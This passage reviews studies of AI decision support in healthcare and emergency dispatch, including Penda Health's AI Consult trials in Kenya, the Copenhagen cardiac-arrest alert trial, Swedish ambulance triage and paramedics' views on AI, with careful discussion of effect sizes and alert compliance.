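The best evidence for a learned model comes from a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with a system that analysed nurses' documentation in real time, compared with 0.95% on units with usual care. The source of the information may be important, because the first Epic model reflected the suspicions of doctors who had already acted on them, whereas nurses' records may contain worries that nobody has acted on yet. But the trial didn't test whether a simple score with the same response from staff would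 have saved as many patients.

Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the staff by randomly assigning wards to a learned model or a simple score and, within each group, sending the alerts either to the patient's own nurse or to a dedicated team. If wards with a dedicated team did equally well with either kind of alert, a hospital would do better to spend its money on staff than on a new model.

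## Language-model advice during a medical consultation

A sepsis alert covers one condition, but a language model can read the notes of a whole consultation and comment on any part of them. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses one such tool, AI Consult. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers treat everything from fevers in infants to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

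### From a button to a background check

Penda's first decision support software applied fixed rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software, along with other improvement work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose which part of the visit to get feedback on, and read the model's reply. Penda's staff audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

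A basic weakness of advice on request is that clinicians have to suspect they need it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A clinician who is sure of that diagnosis has no reason to ask for advice, but an AI tool showed Njeri a yellow box, without being asked, telling her to check the boy's heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day", she says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

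The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, produced that yellow box. It runs in the background of every visit and shows one of three colours:

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Open the message or ignore it |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | Read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing |

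The clinician still makes every decision, and can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing.

### How Penda designed the alerts

Penda at first planned to run the model when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and it was awkward to take them back. The software now sends the notes to the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on. At first, closing a red alert also counted as moving on, which could trigger another alert about a section the clinician was still writing. Engineers fixed this before the launch.

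The model's written instructions, called the prompt, set the threshold for a red alert by describing each colour and giving examples, rather than by using a numerical cutoff. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Early versions also gave red alerts when the patient's history lacked details. These requests for more detail were reasonable, but satisfying them all would have required the clinics to drastically change how they write notes, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It also added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

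The model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on hard medical questions, but Penda chose speed because late advice is hard to act on. After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that replies were slow because so many visits were using the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda can swap in another model without retraining anything, so it may not have to make the same trade-off with newer ones.

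The prompt also contains a summary of Kenyan guidelines and details of Penda's own protocols. Clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop the model from asking for tests that its clinics don't have. Some clinicians still found the advice a poor fit. One complained about getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

The colours correspond only roughly to the quality of care. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found a diagnostic error in 46% of those where the model's last rating of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. Error rates for the choice of tests did not differ by colour.

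### Getting clinicians to act on a red alert

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's final rating of at least one part of the visit was red. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start of the rollout, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge an alert had made little difference to what they did, partly because the tool was slow to reply.

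In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these.

Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed real cases in which an alert had helped. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda taught them to write during it. It also showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. Towards the end, rates rose again among the clinicians who had the highest ones.

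Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a first verdict was red also fell over time, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. This is likely, but the clinicians may also have been learning what to write in the notes to avoid a red alert. A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the record, so Penda's measure alone can't show that care improved.

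### The 2025 study

The rollout gave Korom and colleagues a fairly good experiment. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to get the tool, and the study compared 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study was about AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind:

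| Type of error | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions from a high starting point. The paper's figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits when clinicians had the tool, compared with 34% when they didn't, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

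During the first month, before active deployment, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and that difference could easily have been chance. The larger effect later suggests that the coaching mattered. But Penda also made the tool faster around the same time, and clinicians had more practice with it, so the study can't separate these causes.

The main weakness is that the reviewing physicians saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and their notes grew longer, so some of the improvement may have been in the record rather than the care. Pairs of reviewing physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This disagreement adds noise but is unlikely to have created the difference, because the reviewers didn't know which clinicians had used the tool. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewing physicians and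 took part in the analysis.

Patients in both groups reported similar results. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

### The randomised trial

A second study was designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned the patient after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning the patient came back with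 unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The unadjusted odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it. However, the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means 23% lower odds with the tool.

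The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups saw patients at different clinics. The researchers randomised officers and not patients, and the numbers came out very uneven. At the busiest clinic, Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjustment mostly compares patients within the same clinic, and it also allows for some officers having more failures than others. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can change the answer:

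| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is rare | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 18 of 2,250 (0.8%) |
| Clinic where failure is common | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 70 of 1,750 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

Within each clinic, the odds ratio is about 0.8, which favours the tool. The combined odds ratio favours going without the tool only because more of the patients with the tool attended the clinic where failure is common.

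In the trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Adjustment doesn't usually change a randomised result this much. With only 196 failures in total, a few officers with unusual results could have strongly influenced both the raw and the adjusted figures.

The adjusted result isn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13), which is above the usual 5% threshold. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

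The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it.

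As in the earlier study, the notes improved. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a physician would rate the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear difference in several specific tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but that 4 cents excludes the cost of building and supporting the tool.

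### A thousand red alerts

The trial also measured how often clinicians follow a language model's advice when a real patient is in front of them. The panel of family physicians reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts:

| Rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
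| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

About 92% of the advice was good or mostly good. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716.

At most 232 of those 716 unjustified responses were flat refusals. Even if the panel also objected to every case of full compliance, at least 289 came from officers who followed the advice in part. In the typical unjustified response, the officer may have corrected one item on the list and left the rest.

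This looks like under-reliance, and it is harder to justify than ignoring a sepsis alert. Staff had good reason to doubt the first Epic model, which was wrong about most of the patients it flagged, but only 4% of the advice in these red alerts was unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

Still, advice can be appropriate without being worth the effort of following. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong. An officer may also know things that nobody typed in, for instance that the pharmacy has run out of a drug or that the patient can't afford a test. The 71.6% figure therefore probably overstates how many of the decisions were bad, although unrecorded reasons would have to be very common to explain most of them.

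### Use that fell over four weeks

Busy doctors may use a tool less over time if they have to open it themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30%.

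The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each extra hour on duty. If the odds kept falling at that rate, a doctor who had a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue may explain the fall within a shift, although later hours could also be busier or bring different kinds of patient. It doesn't explain the fall over four weeks, because doctors start each shift afresh. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which cases the tool helped with. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they hadn't rejected it altogether.

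Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department in both units. Consultations with specialists were about nine minutes shorter with the tool, but this could have been due to chance. The developer, Shahar Shelly, had claimed larger effects. *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות* (Hadar, 2026) quoted him in July 2026 as saying that the system had cut the time to admission by an hour and consultations by 25 minutes. Those figures may come from a different period or measure different things, but the trial is the better evidence because it had a comparison group.

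A background check avoids part of this problem, since a tired clinician at Penda still sees the red pop-up. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) also found a clear difference between tools built into clinicians' work and tools that only send passive alerts. But neither Penda's trial nor the one at Rambam compared a background check with advice on request. Penda's experience suggests that clinicians see the advice when the check runs in the background, but that getting them to act on it takes further work. More pop-ups could also add to alert fatigue in a busy emergency department.

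Another advantage of background checking, as done at Penda, is that clinicians have to think first, because they write down their own diagnosis before the model comments on it. Shahaf (2026) reports in *בני אדם טועים יותר* that Shelly has proposed something similar for SHAKED, in which the system would leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete alone.

### Physicians who saw the same patients

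Both Kenyan studies judged the quality of care mainly from written notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Kano, Nigeria, that tested whether such reviews can be trusted. At two clinics, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both plans without being told which was which. Because of a software error, the first patients' plans always appeared in the same order, so the researchers used only the ratings for later patients.

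The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was only about one percentage point lower after the feedback, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a needed medicine, but more included useless tests.

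Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards saw more improvement than the physicians who had examined the patients. Both groups judged the same plans for a subset of 59 patients. The academic doctors found errors in 16 percentage points fewer of the revised plans, while the examining physicians saw a drop of only 4 points, again within the range of chance. The researchers had picked these patients because the physicians' ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot, so the figures don't describe patients in general.

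A manual check suggested that much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often prompted the health worker to deal with it, and the academic doctors valued this more than the physicians did. The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training and high blood pressure does its damage slowly. Or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more treatment was unlikely to work.

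Laboratory tests gave a more objective check for anaemia, urinary infections and malaria. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and one of the additional tests for each condition was positive. They ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria. The feedback did not significantly improve the detection or treatment of any of the three conditions. The physicians were also an imperfect standard, because they failed to order a test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

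The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, despite instructions to be brief. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful advice.

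Part of the trouble was missing information. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. A model that checks notes doesn't have the information their writer missed, although it can sometimes prompt the writer to look for it, as it did with Njeri's patient.

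These results are a good reason to discount the improvement in Penda's notes somewhat, though they don't transfer directly to Kenya. The tool and its prompt were different, the health workers were less broadly trained, and they knew that their plans wouldn't affect anyone.

### Why better plans may not show up within two weeks

If at least some of the improvement at Penda was real, several things could still have kept it from showing up as fewer treatment failures.

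Most patients in primary care get better anyway. In the trial, 98% of patients treated without the tool had no treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Many good corrections also have no effect that a two-week follow-up could detect. One of Penda's red alerts led a clinician to cancel an unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea. The child would probably have recovered either way, and the main benefits are a lower risk of side effects and less antibiotic resistance. Another alert flagged anaemia in a child whom a clinician had diagnosed with tonsillitis, but treating iron deficiency takes months, so the benefit might not show within two weeks.

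Some better decisions may look worse to patients. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. People who come for a prescription may be dissatisfied without one, even if they don't need it.

Clinicians also acted on only part of the advice. If a red alert came before every treatment failure, and following it fully always prevented the failure but following it partly did nothing, then clinicians fully following 19.5% of the alerts would reduce failures from 2.0% to about 1.6%. The trial was designed to detect a fall to 1%.

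The comparison group may have improved too. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers without the tool may have used it before and kept what they had learned. They also worked alongside colleagues who still had it. One clinician in the earlier study had noticed a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues who weren't using the tool. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool had less to improve at Penda than it would in other clinics, because Penda was already auditing its clinicians' work and giving them feedback.

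A larger trial could settle whether the tool prevents treatment failures, but enrolling 139,000 patients would be expensive. Researchers could instead enrol patients at higher risk, such as young infants, and follow them for several months. They could also have a second clinician re-examine a random sample of patients on the same day, as in Kano. This would show much sooner whether the diagnoses had improved along with the notes.

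## Emergency calls, ambulance crews and storm forecasts

Unlike the clinicians at Penda, who could read an alert with the patient in front of them, an emergency dispatcher can't see the patient, has a minute or two, and depends on a frightened caller's description. The most urgent condition to recognise is cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. The dispatcher can tell the caller how to press on the patient's chest (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) until an ambulance arrives, but only after recognising the arrest.

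*Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests, with a range from 46% to 98%. The most common obstacle is agonal breathing, the gasps that can continue after the heart has stopped. It occurs in 30% to 60% of cases. Callers describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and dispatchers often take it for normal breathing. Some patients also jerk as if having a seizure. Recognition is worse when the caller speaks the language poorly or isn't with the patient.

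### The Copenhagen trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, recognize cardiac arrests. Every second during a call, a model estimated the probability of an arrest using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

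The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Because the servers were too small, the model processed only three quarters of the calls, 169,049 in all. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had flagged:

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
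| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls, the model had detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers only 77.5%.

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests overall but 90.5% in the group without alerts, probably because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and a call clear enough for the model is usually clear enough for a dispatcher. By the paper's figures, dispatchers missed about 250 of the 1,110 arrests, and only 54 of those were in the trial's analysis. The model probably missed many of the others too. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis by Blomberg's team of the arrests that the model missed. Common reasons were misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers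 who reported normal breathing, and language barriers, and much the same things mislead dispatchers.

### Why most alerts were wrong

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were for a real arrest, even though its specificity was 97.4%. The formula for positive predictive value explains why. The base rate was 1,110 arrests in 169,049 calls, or 0.66%, so:

PPV = (0.0066 × 0.850) / (0.0066 × 0.850 + 0.9934 × 0.026) ≈ 18%

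In 10,000 calls there would be about 66 cardiac arrests. The model would flag 56 of them, along with 258 of the 9,934 other calls. The dispatchers' specificity was 99.6%, only 2.2 points higher, but that was enough to make 55.8% of their suspicions correct. For half of the model's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to be about 99.4%.

Dispatchers could still have done better by obeying every alert, if recognising more arrests is worth the extra false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers in both groups would then have recognised the 54 arrests they missed. The service would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances, raising the total by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. The service would have sent about 119 ambulances a day instead of 116, and recognised one more arrest every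 nine days.

There were many more false alerts, 4,283, but the figures imply that dispatchers had already sent a full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two thirds of those callers.

Obeying every alert is therefore worthwhile if failing to recognise an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance. That seems likely on a quiet day, since a patient in cardiac arrest who gets no CPR has little chance of surviving. It is less clear when ambulances are scarce, because the next patient may wait longer. Dispatchers also started CPR instructions in only about 70% of the arrests they recognised, so recognising 54 more arrests might lead to instructions in about 37 of them, though nobody knows how many of those patients would have survived.

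Before deciding whether to act on an alert, a dispatcher can ask the caller once more how the patient is breathing. This takes a few seconds and might rule out many false alarms, but the trial didn't test it.

### Whether dispatchers distrusted the model

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and suggest that the dispatchers needed more confidence in the model. However, the trial's main result is only weak evidence that the dispatchers distrusted a model that was better than them at the task.

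The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point improvement, because the model had been about ten points better than dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. It rose by 2.6 points. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. If the 2.6-point improvement were real, the alerts would have prevented about a quarter of the missed arrests. A trial with a good chance of detecting an effect that small would need about 1,700 arrests in each group, roughly five times as many as this one had.

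The timing is better evidence that the alerts had little influence. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. In the other group, recognition came 22 seconds after the suppressed alert. If dispatchers who saw alerts had acted on them immediately, their delay would have been close to zero, not just 2 seconds shorter than the other group's.

That still doesn't show why. Distrust is one explanation. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the software didn't explain its predictions, so dispatchers had little help in judging an alert. But even a dispatcher who trusted the model completely and knew its record would have had good reason to keep asking questions, because more than four in five alerts were false. Some dispatchers may have been listening to the caller and not looking at the screen.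 The researchers say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training.

Dispatchers also rarely learned anything from an alert that they would not have found out anyway. In the control group, the software suppressed 2,661 alerts, and only 32 of them were for analyzed arrests that the dispatcher then missed. At that rate, a dispatcher would see about 83 alerts for each one that could help them recognize an arrest they would otherwise miss. The staff who ignored hospital sepsis alerts had a similar experience. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so what they learned from visible alerts may have improved their performance on calls where alerts were suppressed. That would make the alerts look less useful than they were.

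To test for distrust directly, researchers would have to ask dispatchers why they ignored particular alerts, or vary the share of false alerts and see whether dispatchers responded differently. The best cases to start with would be the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18, of which only two were randomised trials. The second trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), took place in two Swedish regions. It deals with a different decision, which is who gets an ambulance first when there aren't enough free for every patient who needs one.

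The trial covered adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance, but not an urgent one. When an ambulance became free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher pressed a button to compare them. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score and showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding which patient would get the ambulance.

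The model used the answers recorded during the call, the nurses' typed notes, and facts such as the patient's age. It predicted four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. The researchers combined the four predictions using weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. They judged the decisions by the National Early Warning Score, which the model had not learned to predict, calculated from the first vital signs measured after the call. A decision counted as correct if the patient with the highest score got the first ambulance, or if the scores were tied.

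| Who chose | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the model | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the model | 68.3% |
| The model's choice every time | 72.2% |

Dispatchers working alone were only about seven points better than chance, which shows how hard it is to compare patients by phone. The model nearly doubled that margin and also seems to have sped up the decision. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the model and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

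Seeing the model's advice raised the share of cases in which dispatchers chose the model's patient from 54.0% to 80.9%. They overrode the advice in the other 19.1%, which lowered the share of correct choices from the model's 72.2% to 68.3%. In those cases, the dispatchers must therefore have been correct about 20 percentage points less often than the model.

Dispatchers followed the model's first choice about equally often whether it was marked high-confidence (81.7%) or low-confidence (80.3%). The marker should have helped them choose when to override, since the first choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Spangler and colleagues also estimated that if the model had decided the high-confidence cases and dispatchers the rest, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, which is no better than following the model throughout.

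The evidence for the model is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 (p = 0.047). The researchers had to estimate some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that the random seed used for those estimates can determine whether the result is significant. They stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may also have tried to repeat the draw when the model's advice didn't appear, which could explain the unequal group sizes of 660 and 585. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". Early warning scores are only a rough guide to who needs an ambulance most, and the trial did not show that more patients survived.

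Even so, the advice clearly influenced Swedish dispatchers more than the alerts influenced those in Copenhagen. The design of the tools may partly explain the difference. Swedish dispatchers pressed a button to get advice when they already had to choose which patient would go first. Following the advice required no extra ambulance, so it couldn't cause a false alarm in the usual sense. In Copenhagen, an alert interrupted a conversation, and following it meant sending resources that the dispatcher might not otherwise have sent.

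The Swedish trial lasted nearly four years, far longer than the four weeks in which use of SHAKED fell among tired emergency doctors. Spangler and colleagues found no significant decline in how often dispatchers followed the model, but they couldn't rule out a large one. Their best estimate was that the odds of dispatchers following it fell by 2% a month, which would add up to about 60% over the whole trial.

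### A stroke model that has not met live calls

Most other work on dispatch has not reached live use. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 11 developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source. None of the 11 validated the model externally or checked its calibration.

*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 2,980 calls to the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. One part analyses a transcript of the call, and another uses hospital records and prescriptions, which dispatchers there can't easily consult. Together they detected 81.0% of strokes with a specificity of 79.6%. The model also detected 9 of 14 strokes that the dispatchers had missed, and correctly ruled out 9 of 41 that they had wrongly suspected. These two groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but the results suggest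 that the records add information the dispatchers lack.

In the test data, 23% of the callers had a stroke, so a little over half of the model's positive results were correct. Strokes are far rarer in ordinary work. Based on the study's figures, probably a little over 400 of the centre's roughly 56,000 calls a year are strokes that no doctor has already assessed. At that rate, only about 3% of alerts would be correct, and operators would get around 30 false alarms a day. Iversen and colleagues had not yet tuned the threshold, and the centre could run the model only on calls where a stroke is plausible. But in its present form, the model would raise far more false alerts for each true one than the model in Copenhagen.

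### What an ambulance crew has to keep in mind

After the call, the ambulance crew has to work out what is happening from the information it has. Researchers call this situational awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used definition divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A paramedic might notice that an injured patient's pulse is rising and blood pressure is falling, understand that the patient is probably bleeding internally, and expect a collapse before the ambulance reaches the hospital. A mistake at one level carries over to the next. Crew members also need enough shared awareness to act together without explaining everything to each other.

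For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 American paramedics and emergency medical technicians in June and July 2025. Nineteen of them described how information degrades on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Another would hear over the radio that a patient was unresponsive, then read seconds later that the problem was seizures. Under stress, some also missed things outside the immediate task. They coped by relying on protocols they had practised until they were automatic.

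Hou and colleagues listed the technology crews already use and found that nearly all of it requires the eyes and hands. Crews can use the radio throughout a response partly because a paramedic can listen while looking at the patient. Another screen would compete for the attention that the first level of situational awareness requires.

Participants suggested 11 kinds of AI support, which the researchers assigned to stages of the response. Most of the participants' worries were not about a particular stage, so the last column below places each one where it would matter most:

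| Stage | What AI might support | What it might disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch call and drive to the scene | Transcribing speech, recording events | Dispatch software may ask only basic questions |
| Arrival and first contact | Transcribing speech, recording events | Software may miss danger at the scene or the patient's manner |
| Assessment and treatment | Protocol steps, doses, heart tracings, possible diagnoses | The clinician looks at a screen instead of the patient, or a novice follows bad advice |
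| Drive to the hospital | The same, plus checking a drug before the crew gives it | The connection fails in a rural area |
| Handover and afterwards | Passing on what happened, writing the report | Patient data leaks, or managers use it to monitor staff |

Accuracy was the most common concern, raised by 19 of the 25. Fifteen thought AI could distract them or add to their mental load, and 11 feared losing professional control. One paramedic worried that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around".

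AI could also weaken the second and third levels of awareness. Drawing on earlier research, Hou and colleagues argue that a crew can't easily fit a result into its understanding of the patient without knowing where the result came from. Step-by-step recommendations may keep the crew from thinking about how the patient's condition will change. Hou and colleagues suggest spoken output, trends instead of single readings, and software that just collects data during the most serious emergencies.

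These ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test them. The researchers asked participants to imagine AI that was 100% accurate, so the list of suggested uses shows where crews would like help, not what they would accept from a tool that makes mistakes. The paper concludes in one place that nearly all the suggestions concern assessment, treatment and the drive to the hospital, but in another that clinicians rarely wanted AI during assessment and treatment. The list supports the first conclusion. Crews seem to want help most when they have the least attention to spare, which makes the choice between speech and a screen more important.

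### Triage when no answer is right

In the Swedish trial, researchers could check each decision against the patients' vital signs, but some triage decisions have no comparable test. If a medic can treat only one of two badly wounded people, and one is more likely to survive while the other is in greater danger now, trained medics may disagree without either being wrong. Dispatch research already shows some of this disagreement. In a study described by Lee and colleagues, a language model chose which ambulance request should come first. It agreed with paramedics in 76.5% of scenarios overall, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous.

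In 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme called In the Moment to study difficult decisions, with battlefield and mass-casualty triage as its main examples. The programme tries to describe how trusted experts decide, rather than train an algorithm to find a correct answer. Researchers give experts difficult scenarios and use the experts' choices to estimate attributes such as how they trade one value against another. The researchers then build algorithms that can take on a similar profile and measure how closely each algorithm's profile matches the expert's. The programme's central hypothesis is that a closer match makes people more willing to delegate a decision to the algorithm.

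DARPA has compared this to medical imaging, where experts often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. If software draws an outline within the range of theirs, it is performing comparably to the experts, even though nobody knows exactly where the edge is.

This approach makes the values behind a decision visible, which is useful when a model would otherwise apply a weighting that nobody chose. But a close match to an expert shows only that the algorithm would decide as that person would. If the expert is wrong about which injuries are survivable, the algorithm may copy the mistake. Researchers should check such factual beliefs against outcomes and use matching only for values. Somebody also has to decide whose values the algorithm should copy, and the wounded and the commander may choose different people.

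### Forecasters who soon learn who was right

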